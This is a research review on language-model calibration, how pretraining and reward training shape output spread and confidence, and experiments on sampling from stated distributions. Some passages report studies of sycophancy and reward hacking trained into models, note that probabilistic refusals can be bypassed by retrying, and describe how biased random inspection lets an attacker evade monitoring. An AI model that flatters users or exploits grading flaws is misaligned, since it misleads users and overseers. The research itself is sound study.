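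Matching a population is also harder than matching the text that people write. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. And a model can express doubt about the population itself only in words, not through its samples. If it gives equal weight to 10% and 20% as the share of flat-Earthers, 15% of its simulated respondents will say "flat", just as they would if it were sure the share was 15%.

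The uncertainty in a diagnosis matters to the person asking, who will probably ask only once. Suppose the symptoms point to a harmless illness with 95% probability and a dangerous one with 5%. If the model samples its answer in proportion to these probabilities, one patient in twenty hears only about the dangerous illness and the other nineteen hear nothing about it. If it always gives the most likely diagnosis, nobody hears about the dangerous illness. It would be better for the model to list both illnesses with their odds, or to ask about a symptom that would distinguish them. Yona and colleagues make a similar comparison, saying that people trust a doctor because she reliably separates diagnoses from hypotheses, even though she doesn't know everything.

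Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether models can describe their own answer distributions in a single response. With Qwen2.5-72B, the single most likely answer left out alternatives from the model's answer distribution on 46% of questions. When asked to reason about the possibilities and then summarise them, the model made the opposite error on 36% of questions, offering several answers although its samples all agreed. Models trained with RLVR did no better. Drawing 10 or 20 samples and having the model summarise them worked in almost every model. On one set of questions, these summaries included the true answer 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the single answer, although they were also longer. Spread across samples can therefore be useful even to someone who wants the uncertainty in words, because the samples supply the alternatives to describe.

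When a request is creative, or asks for any French city, variety in the answers isn't a sign of doubt. A bakery may be happy with the model's most likely slogan as long as it doesn't have to share it with a thousand other bakeries. Stating the probabilities helps little here, and Wagner and Abend note that listing alternatives quickly becomes too long for outputs such as stories.

Sampling in proportion to belief does the most harm when a model is deciding whether to refuse. If a model gives a 60% probability that a request is dangerous and therefore refuses it 60% of the time, a user who tries five times has a 92% chance of getting an answer at least once. It would be better to set a threshold based on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and apply it the same way every time. The uncertainty then affects where the threshold lies and how the model explains its decision.

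### Training descriptions to match behaviour

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose to train for this kind of agreement directly. Ordinary training grades each answer separately. They add a function φ that grades several prompts and answers together, for example with 0 if two answers are consistent and −1 if they contradict each other. In one version of the proposal, training maximises

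ordinary objective + λ × average φ,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The prompts might be two wordings of the same question. One of them can also ask about the model's behaviour on the others, such as whether it would refuse a certain request. Training can then change the description to fit the behaviour or the behaviour to fit the description.

The model first states its confidence, the probability that it will answer a question correctly, and then answers the question many times. A grader marks the answers, and a proper scoring rule compares the stated probability with the share that were right. If six out of ten are right, stating 60% scores best. The method works even if the model gives the same answer every time, so that its samples for each question are all right or all wrong. If such a model is right on 60% of questions but can't distinguish those questions from the rest,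 stating 60% still gives it the best expected score.

The grader needs reference answers, as Pres and colleagues acknowledge. Without them, training could only compare a model's description with its samples, which can agree even when both are wrong. For example, a model might always answer "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France and correctly predict that it will. Training might even make things worse, because a model can easily be consistent by always giving the same answer and claiming certainty. Pres and colleagues warn about such degenerate solutions, including a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They would combine the method with ordinary training or limit how far the model can move from its starting point. They also accept that consistency doesn't guarantee honesty.

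Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found this danger in related methods. They trained flaws into open models, producing 108 flawed versions, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One flaw was sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user who says the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Depending on the method, consistency training reduced sycophancy in 12% to 42% of runs and increased it more often. But in 80% of runs, two of the methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded.

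Africa and Mani argue that consistency training tends to reinforce stable flaws and remove fragile ones. But in their follow-up tests, fine-tuning on the model's own outputs, without selecting for consistency, accounted for much of the improvement. The evidence is also indirect, since most of the seven methods make answers agree with each other rather than train a model to describe its own accuracy.

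### When neither samples nor words carry the uncertainty

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well detectors catch the consistent errors that Farquhar and colleagues warn about. An error counted as consistent if the model repeated it in all 15 samples and in its most likely answer. Entropy over meanings scored 0.82 to 0.92 at identifying errors that varied, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.36 to 0.54 at identifying consistent ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more.

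The samples were drawn at temperature 0.5, which exaggerates agreement. If a one-token answer has an 80% probability and a single alternative, all 15 samples will give it about 40% of the time at that temperature, compared with 4% at temperature 1. So the model was probably uncertain about some of the errors it repeated. A second model can help find repeated errors, since Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeated one.

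Models' hedging phrases don't yet reliably convey their uncertainty. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely", they measured how well the model's claims held up across repeated samples. Within a dataset, the averages for different phrases typically varied by only 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the phrases was fairly consistent across datasets, but for several models this was largely because unhedged sentences counted as a category. Without them, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The test judges hedges by consistency across samples, so it would also penalise a model that always repeated its best guess and hedged it according to its chance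 of being right.

Abstaining can keep errors from users, but it can also withhold many correct answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with well-calibrated confidence was wrong on 25% of questions. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its correct answers, because right and wrong answers often had similar confidence. Hedging would have kept those correct answers available to users.

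Without any of these signals, a user can't tell which answers need checking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to invented court cases and wrong drug doses that models present with complete confidence, and to evidence that people are more likely to act on an answer that sounds sure. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools, may also act when it should have asked, and a model that writes training data can pass its confident errors on to the next model. Users also can't easily look up how far to trust a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

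## Why likelihood training and reward training lead to different spreads

Pretraining minimises log loss, so in principle it favours probabilities that match the model's uncertainty. Reward training for correct answers maximises the linear score, so it favours always giving the likeliest answer. In practice the contrast is less simple, because pretraining scores tokens, not whole answers, and developers usually restrain reward training with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

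### Why log loss tends to calibrate whole answers

Nothing in pretraining mentions the total probability of "Paris" over all its wordings, so it isn't obvious why that total should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it with a theorem about simple corrections. Suppose that on questions where a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer is right only 60% of the time. An obvious correction is to make every wording of the top answer less likely on those questions. Multiply the probability of each such wording by e^*t*, with *t* negative, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The average log loss on those questions then changes by

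log(0.3 + 0.7e^*t*) − 0.6*t*,

where log is the natural logarithm, as it is in the rest of this section unless the units are bits. The first term comes from the rescaling, and the second from the 60% of questions where the top answer is right. At *t* = 0 the slope is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so a small negative *t* lowers the loss. The lowest point is at *t* = −0.44, where the top answer's probability is exactly 60% and the model saves 0.033 bits per question.

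If the top answer had been right 70% of the time, the slope at *t* = 0 would have been zero. Because the curve bends upwards everywhere, no value of *t* would then have lowered the loss. The theorem extends this to a family of corrections, each assigning some *t* between −1 and 1 to every level of confidence. For any model, any way of grouping answers and any set of questions, the model's confidence in its top answer is calibrated exactly when no correction in the family lowers its average log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, that a model is close to calibrated if and only if no correction lowers its loss by much.

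This proof doesn't establish that any real model is calibrated. That takes two further steps, which Nakkiran and colleagues have only partly proved.

One assumption is that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. This is plausible for language models because developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training for accuracy after the loss on held-out images starts to rise, and some of these classifiers are badly overconfident. Training on log loss is therefore not enough, because the loss also has to be low on new cases.

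The other step is to show that the correction is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely it must adjust the probabilities of its first token. Suppose an answer that begins with "It's" ends up as Paris 90% of the time. The correction then multiplies the probability of "It's" by 0.1 + 0.9e^*t*, or about 0.68, before rescaling, while a first token that always leads to Lyon keeps a factor of 1. The correction therefore depends, at every token, on how likely the answer is to end up as Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could make the correction if it had these probabilities, but they don't prove that training would find such a circuit.

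In practice they reduce the condition to whether the model can predict the distribution of its own answers to a question before it writes anything. It doesn't have to identify the correct answer. A model can plausibly make this prediction when asked for the capital of France. It usually can't for a long mathematics problem, because it has to work through the steps before it can predict its answer, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration there. The group's experiments on released models largely fit this pattern.

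The argument covers only the probability of the top answer, because calibrating the whole distribution would involve far more corrections than a model could plausibly learn. The argument also assumes that the questions resemble the training data. The same reasoning applies to supervised fine-tuning, which also uses log loss. The theory doesn't predict calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but Nakkiran and colleagues note that it doesn't rule it out.

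### The optimum of reward training

Write π₀(*y*) for the base model's probability of answer *y*, π(*y*) for the tuned model's and *r*(*y*) for the reward. The standard objective to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved from the base model:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)).

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training subtracts β times the divergence from the average reward. If β is 0.1, an extra unit of divergence is worth accepting only if it raises the average reward by at least 0.1.

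The best distribution has a simple formula:

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. This result is well known, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a proof along these lines. DPO is derived from the same formula.

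Suppose a set of questions asks in which of two towns various minor politicians were born. All the base model knows is that the larger town is right 60% of the time. It names the larger town in 60% of samples and the smaller one in 40%, so it is calibrated. A program then gives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The model can't tell the questions apart and must use the same probabilities on all of them, so only the average rewards matter. These are 0.6 for the larger town and 0.4 for the smaller. The tuned model's odds on the larger town are

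(0.6 / 0.4) × exp((0.6 − 0.4) / β).

With β at 0.1 this is 1.5 × 7.39, or about 11 to 1.

| Model | Probability of larger town | How often larger town is right | Chance that one sample is right | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 60% | 52% | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Tuned, β = 1 | 65% | 60% | 53% | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Tuned, β = 0.1 | 92% | 60% | 58% | 0.68 | 1.51 |
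| Tuned, β = 0.01 | practically 100% | 60% | 60% | 0.80 | 11.8 |

At β = 0.01, the samples almost always give the same answer, which is wrong four times in ten. The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(*r*/β) as the strength of new evidence. At β = 0.1, training shifts the model as much as new evidence favouring the larger town by 7.4 to 1 would. But there is no new evidence, because the base model's 60/40 split already reflected how often the larger town is right.

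Now suppose training teaches the model to tell the questions apart, perhaps by working out a politician's birthplace from the school he attended. On each question, the right town now has a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. With β at 0.1, the odds on the right town are at least (0.4/0.6) × e¹⁰, or about 15,000 to 1. The samples agree almost perfectly here too, but the confidence is justified because the model is almost always right.

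Much real training probably falls between these cases. Suppose the schools only divide the questions into two halves, and the larger town is right 90% of the time in one half and 30% in the other. The model's best guess is then right 80% of the time, up from 60%. But with β at 0.1, the model gives that guess a probability of 99.98% in one half and 97% in the other, or about 99% on average. Its confidence has risen by 39 points and its accuracy by only 20, so it is overconfident by 19 points.

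### Small reward differences and equal rewards

Dividing one answer's optimal probability by another's removes *Z*:

π\*(*a*) / π\*(*b*) = π₀(*a*) / π₀(*b*) × exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) / β).

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to explain why tuned models lose variety. The ratio grows exponentially with the difference in reward. If β is 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In RLHF the reward is a predicted rating, so a slight preference among raters could determine nearly every sample.

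When two answers have the same reward, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the base model. Suppose a base model asked for any French city says "Paris" ten times as often as "Nice". Both answers are correct and get the same reward, so the ideal tuned model still says "Paris" ten times as often, whatever the strength of the penalty, β.

GX-Chen and colleagues stress that these effects come from the objective, so a better optimisation algorithm would only reproduce them more exactly. Swapping the two distributions inside reward training's KL penalty doesn't reliably help either. The swapped version, forward KL, leads to a different optimum that may still leave out good answers, despite its reputation for preserving variety.

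Their remedy is to change the rewards. Two answers are equally likely at the optimum if the reward for the rarer one is higher by β times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities under the base model. Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA) picks a good answer that the base model gives often and raises the rewards of the other good answers to meet this condition. With β at 0.1, "Nice" would need a bonus of 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23, to become as common as "Paris". In tests on language models and on models that design molecules, MARA increased variety without reducing quality.

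Equal probabilities suit the request for any French city, but they aren't calibrated in general. If both towns qualified as good answers under MARA, its target would be 50/50, even though the evidence supports 60/40.

### Binary rewards

Dymetman examines the case where every reward is 1 or 0, as in much of RLVR. Without a KL penalty, a model that always gives the same right answer gets as much reward as one that varies among all the right answers, so both are optimal. Even a small penalty leaves only one optimum. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, that optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the right ones scaled up in proportion.

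If the base model is right with probability *A*, the optimum is right with probability

*A* e^(1/β) / (1 − *A* + *A* e^(1/β)).

To reach 90% accuracy, β has to be about 0.23 if the base model starts at 10%, but about 0.45 if it starts at 50%. The same β can therefore produce very different amounts of sharpening, and Dymetman suggests choosing a target accuracy instead.

For a factual question the filtered model is always right, so its confidence is justified. Problems arise when the model being trained can't represent the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates this with a small simulation in which a model generates three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible sequences. The base model gives these nine a total probability of about 35%. The model being trained chooses each symbol based only on the one before it,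 so it can't check the last symbol against the first.

At β = 0.2, this model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can write by repeating one digit, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. At β = 0.01, its entropy was about 0.06 bits, compared with 2.9 for the filtered model. Dymetman also measured the total variation distance from the filtered model, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The distance levelled off near 0.67, although a model with the same limitation could have reached about 0.37.

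The two-town model has the same problem. Its filtered version would name the right town for every politician, but the model doesn't have the information to do that, so its most accurate option is to name the larger town every time. This makes it overconfident, whereas in the simulation the only result is a loss of variety, because 000 is always valid.

A model that could represent the filtered distribution also collapsed when Dymetman trained it with a very small β from the start, because the early steps drove it towards a single sequence. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced this collapse. Dymetman presents the link between small β and collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem about language models.

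### Training without a penalty

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how probabilities change during training when the objective is the average reward alone. They assume a softmax over complete answers and infinitely small training steps. For any two answers *i* and *j*,

rate of change of log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ,

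where *a* is an answer's reward minus the model's current average. Each answer's own probability multiplies its update, so common answers gain faster than rare ones even when they are equally good.

For example, suppose two right answers have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a wrong one has 50%. The common right answer starts out 1.5 times as likely as the rare one. Solving the equation shows that this ratio grows to 4.8 when the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, and to about 38 when it has fallen to 0.01%. So as the model learns to avoid the wrong answer, it also makes one of the right answers much less likely. The effect weakens as the wrong answer disappears, because *a* approaches zero for both right answers.

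Sinha and colleagues show this on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR that compares several attempts at the same problem. Early in training, attempts reached both destinations, but by the end nearly all of them went to the one with 35 routes. Training could similarly favour an answer that has more wordings or lines of reasoning than its rivals.

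They propose dividing each reward by the current probability of the answer that earned it. This cancels the advantage of common answers, so training settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards. In the two-town example, average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 would lead to calibrated probabilities of 60% and 40%. Calibration is expected because, when a question has one right answer with a reward of 1, the division turns the average update into the gradient of the logarithm of that answer's probability, which makes the method equivalent to training on log loss.

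Sinha and colleagues tested the method for variety, not calibration. They used HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known list of acceptable solutions, and measured how much of the list a tuned model's samples covered. Compared with ordinary GRPO, coverage rose from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 9.5% to 61% for logical rules. The practical version has to estimate each answer's probability from a small group of samples, and coverage depends heavily on the group's size. With groups of four, coverage of the causal graphs was only 18%.

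*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that when the penalty is part of the objective, the optimum with any positive β leaves some probability on every answer the base model could give. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call collapse inevitable under expected reward, whatever regularisation a developer adds. In practice, though, the remaining probability can be tiny. In the two-town example with β at 0.01, the smaller town keeps a probability of about one in 700 million.

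In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) simulated a choice among 100 possible actions, with two separate regions of equally good ones. GRPO kept both regions at every positive β. Self-distillation, which trains a model to match the predictions it makes when given a correct solution, kept only the region the base model slightly favoured. Its optimum favours answers that resemble the solution shown, and that solution is more likely to come from the region the base model favoured. The probabilities of equally correct answers can therefore grow further apart even at the optimum, which doesn't happen under the ideal form of reward training.

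### When reward training need not cause overconfidence

These results concern ideal optima and small simulations, so they don't predict how overconfident a particular model will be. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers don't always include an explicit KL penalty, but that they start from the base model and rarely train until the model stops changing. Stopping early, like a KL penalty, limits how far the model moves from its starting point, but nobody can determine the equivalent β from a training recipe. Some measured changes are in the expected direction. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made it more overconfident.

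Sharpening can improve calibration if the base model is underconfident, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for base models that reason before answering mathematics problems. Suppose a base model splits its answers 60/40, but the more common answer is right 95% of the time. The average rewards are then 0.95 and 0.05, and a β of about 0.35 raises the common answer's probability to 95%, matching its accuracy. A β of 0.1 would raise it to 99.99%, making the model overconfident.

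More accurate rewards don't remove this dependence on β. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) proposes that answers with a reward of 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time, and argues that this makes KL-penalised training a principled Bayesian update. Such rewards would keep a model from learning a judge's mistakes. But the average rewards in the two-town example already match the true frequencies, and training with a small β still exaggerates the difference between them.

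A reward can also score the confidence that a model states with its answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that such rewards encourage both accuracy and calibration under certain conditions. One scheme that meets these conditions adds a Brier score to a fixed reward for a correct answer. Under that scheme, the two-town model would get the highest average reward by always naming the larger town and stating 60% confidence.

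## Experiments where the right probabilities are known

Reward training can make a model's answers agree more than its information justifies. This is hard to confirm on factual questions, because the training may also have improved that information. A fair coin avoids this problem because no training can make the next toss more predictable. If a model asked to toss a fair coin gives heads in 95% of samples, nothing it has learned could justify the extra 45 percentage points. The same applies to dice, and to any request that states the odds, such as "answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%".

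Researchers need to compare a tuned model with the stated odds, not just with the base model. A base model that splits 50/50 on this request is too spread out, and tuning that moved it to 70/30 would lower the entropy and improve the match. Most of the studies therefore measure how far the samples are from the target, often as a total variation distance. A model that always answers A is 0.30 away from the 70/30 target. One that always gives the same number when asked for a random number from 1 to 5 is 0.80 away.

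### Requests for a random draw

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, sent GPT-4o each request in 200 separate calls at temperature 1. When they asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, the model returned 42 in 78% of calls. Only 15 different numbers appeared, whereas 200 fair draws would produce about 87. For integers from 1 to 10 it returned 7 in 97% of calls, and for a coin toss it returned heads in 85%. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model never gave it but returned 37 in 52% of calls, so the concentration isn't specific to 42.

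Stating the odds didn't make the model's answers match them. For six different distributions, the model gave the same answer in at least 94% of calls. With a target of 70% A and 30% B, it answered A all 200 times, and with the odds reversed it answered B all 200 times. The stated odds therefore affected which answer it gave, but not how often. When another prompt asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4, the model always answered 1.

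A higher temperature can't repair this, as the logits show. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of their odds, so a 70/30 split needs a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The measured gap was 14.75, which corresponds to odds of about 2.5 million to 1. Without any mention of the 70/30 split, the gap was only 6.5, so stating the odds made the answer more certain. Restoring the split would take a temperature of about 17 (14.75 divided by 0.85), which would also make thousands of irrelevant tokens likely. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tried temperatures up to 10. The samples still failed the statistical tests, and the models often failed to put a number where the prompt asked for one.

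Jang and colleagues repeated the tests on five other tuned models. When asked for an integer from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of calls. GPT-5.4 did much better. It gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up in 11% of calls. On five stated distributions, its average distance from the target was 0.29, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o. That is still far from accurate, but it shows that tuned models can differ greatly.

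A larger survey of models found worse results, partly because its test is stricter. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions with 1,000 separate calls for each. Ten of the models failed on every distribution. But with 1,000 tosses of a 70/30 coin, the test rejects any model whose share of heads is off by about 4 percentage points or more, so a model can fail even if its answers vary.

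These biases can cause practical problems. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. An attacker who picks one server escapes inspection 75% of the time if the draw is fair. An attacker who picked the server that the model inspected least would escape 97% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

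### From base model to tuned model

Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions to find out whether tuning causes the concentration. The targets were a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and three distributions over the numbers 1 to 5. A perfect sampler's average distance from these targets would be about 0.04, because 200 draws rarely match the odds exactly. A model that always gave the most probable answer would average 0.54.

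| Model family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned Qwen model matches the figure for complete collapse on each of the five targets. Tuning did help Llama on the 70/30 choice, reducing its distance from 0.15 to 0.02. The base models were not good samplers either, as all three missed by 0.30 or more on the two uneven distributions over five numbers.

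The prompts differed, however. Base models don't reliably follow a bare instruction, so they received three worked examples, while the tuned models received only the request. Jang and colleagues dealt with this by using the base model's prompt throughout and changing only the weights, according to

weights = base + α × (tuned − base).

Here α = 0 is the base model, α = 1 is the tuned model, and α = 1.25 goes a quarter further in the same direction. The table gives the average distance from the target.

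| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to supervised fine-tuning | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The distance rises with the size of the update in both families, apart from a negligible dip at the start for OLMo-2. Most of the original difference for Qwen comes from the weights, but part of it comes from the prompts. Qwen's tuned version has a distance of 0.459 with the base model's prompt and 0.540 with its own.

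OLMo-2's developers released the model from each stage of training, so the researchers could also test each one. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. RLVR added the least, but it was applied after the other two stages, so these results don't show how much it would change a base model on its own.

The increase from supervised fine-tuning is hard to explain by rewards alone, because this stage minimises log loss, as pretraining does. The tuned Mistral model is further evidence against that explanation, since its developers describe it as fine-tuned without RLHF. The increase may instead arise because log loss trains a model to match its examples. If the example responses to "pick a random number" are mostly 7 or 42, or if there are few such examples and nearly all the other prompts have one good answer,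 a model can fit the examples well and become a poor sampler. None of these experiments tests that explanation.

Extra training doesn't by itself move a model further from the right probabilities. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model with further pretraining on trillions of tokens that aren't instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

Distance can increase for reasons other than a loss of spread. In the interpolation test, Jang and colleagues also recorded the probability each model assigned to its top answer. A perfect sampler would average 0.46 on these targets. OLMo-2 averaged 0.40 before supervised fine-tuning and 0.48 after it, so the fine-tuned model was about as concentrated as it should have been on average, even though its distance had risen to 0.317. It must have put probability on the wrong answers, or been too concentrated on some targets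 and too spread out on others. Qwen's average rose from 0.59 to 0.85, so it was clearly too concentrated after fine-tuning.

Other groups have found the same difference between base and tuned models. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) read next-token probabilities directly, using short stories. In one story, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%. Across eight open models, tuning lowered the entropy by an average of 0.50 bits on stories about colours and 1.19 bits on random numbers from a stated range. On the random numbers, tuning raised the top answer's average probability from 28% to 66%, while the correct value was 23%.

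In the same study, the base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours in the story, while the tuned models put 54% to 100% on them. Tuning therefore made models better at identifying the valid answers but worse at dividing probability between them. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge their assumption that the continuation of a story should match the odds in it. Someone could reasonably finish Tommy's story with "red" every time. For the tuned models, however, the prompts explicitly asked for probabilities that match the numbers.

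West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, extended the comparison to models with 70 billion parameters, about ten times the size of those in the table. They sampled 1,500 integers between 0 and 10 from Llama-3.1 and four tuned versions of it, at each of two sizes. The base models gave 7 more often than any other number, and tuning made this bias much stronger. By a standard measure, the tuned models were roughly ten or more times further from uniform than the base models. The larger models were further from uniform than the smaller ones.

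When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in one response, the tuned models' overall counts of each number looked much more even, but most often no number appeared twice in a response. Picking each number at random with equal probability would produce a sequence without repeats only about once in 650 attempts. The base models repeated numbers about as often as chance would predict. In a hiding game against an opponent who could see the model's probabilities, the 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5% of rounds, while its tuned versions won between 31% and 53%.

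### Stating a distribution and drawing from it

Tuned models can state distributions that they can't sample from. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight kinds of prompt that asked for one draw per call. Some prompts included the model's measured bias, named the problem or supplied 20 shuffled examples in the right proportions. For all eight, the average distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52. Two other prompts asked for the whole distribution in one response, either as a list of 20 draws or as percentages for ordinary software to sample from. Both had an average distance of 0.03, about as small as chance allows.

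One of the eight prompts gave the model a method that should work, which was to write down a random number between 0 and 1 and then convert it into an answer. For the 70/30 target, any number below 0.7 means A. But the numbers the model wrote for this target all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. For two of the distributions over five numbers, the final answer usually didn't correspond to the random number the model had just written.

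One objection is that describing a distribution is an easier task, because if the prompt says 70/30, the model only has to copy the figures. Jang and colleagues accept this, but reply that many applications depend on the harder task. Their analysis of the lists supports the objection. Across ten lists for the same target, the entries came in nearly the same order and the coin tosses tended to alternate, so the model was laying out the right proportions rather than making 20 draws. The distance was 0.20 or less when the list had five entries, but went back up to between 0.30 and 0.60 when it had only one.

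Lists are also reliable only for simple distributions. When Zhao and colleagues asked for 1,000 draws in one response, the median model passed the test on 7% of the distributions.

But difficulty doesn't explain why tuning makes sampling worse. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B can also write lists in roughly the right proportions. Tuning slightly reduced the average distance for lists, from 0.08 to 0.06, but increased it for single draws, from 0.19 to 0.34. For a single draw, the model only has to give "A" and "B" the right probabilities, because software makes the random choice at every token.

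Gu and colleagues separated the arithmetic from the random choice by putting a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt and asking the model to convert it into a draw. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for random digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed it for a bell curve. Without the number, the larger models failed both. Supplying the number turns the request into a calculation with one right answer, which tuned models are good at. When models had to choose a starting number for a random number generator themselves, their choices showed the same bias as before.

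In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can recognise the odds behind a set of coin tosses. They showed 100 tosses to Llama-3.1-70B and asked whether they came from a coin with a given chance of landing on 1. The model was usually right about tosses from a computer program. When shown tosses it had generated itself, it often matched them with coins more biased towards 1 than the coin it had tried to imitate. Recognising a distribution is harder than copying numbers from a prompt, so the gap between the model's judgments and its samples isn't limited to tasks where it can copy the odds.

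Xiao and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias with rejection sampling. In this method, a program tosses a fair coin and a second step decides whether to keep the result. To turn a fair coin into one that lands heads 70% of the time, the second step keeps every head and 43% of the tails, and the program tosses again after each rejection. The kept results are 70% heads, because 1 / (1 + 0.43) = 0.70. The researchers asked the language model to decide whether to keep each toss.

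This still requires a random decision, but only for tails, because the model can keep every head. Errors in handling the tails also partly cancel out. If the model keeps 55% of tails instead of 43%, heads make up 64.5% of the results, so a 12-point error shrinks to less than 6 points. Across 101 coins with different odds, Llama's average error fell from 0.20 with direct sampling to 0.06. A perfect sampler would have had an average error of about 0.03, because each coin was tossed only 100 times.

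The prompt's wording also affected accuracy. For direct sampling, Llama's average error was 0.25 when the prompt gave only the chance of a 1, and 0.12 when it gave the chances of both outcomes. The best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

People have a similar problem. Lovering and colleagues asked ten volunteers and three GPT models to play 100 rounds of a game in which the best strategy is to choose heads or tails at random. 7% of the human sequences passed a test for randomness, compared with 19% to 43% of the models' sequences and 98% of those from a computer's random number generator. But the models, unlike the people, had software making a random choice for them at every step.

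### Survey populations as a target

Opinion surveys also provide known distributions of answers, which a model playing randomly chosen respondents should match. Researchers use models in place of respondents, a practice they call silicon sampling. They typically describe a different person in each prompt and tally the answers.

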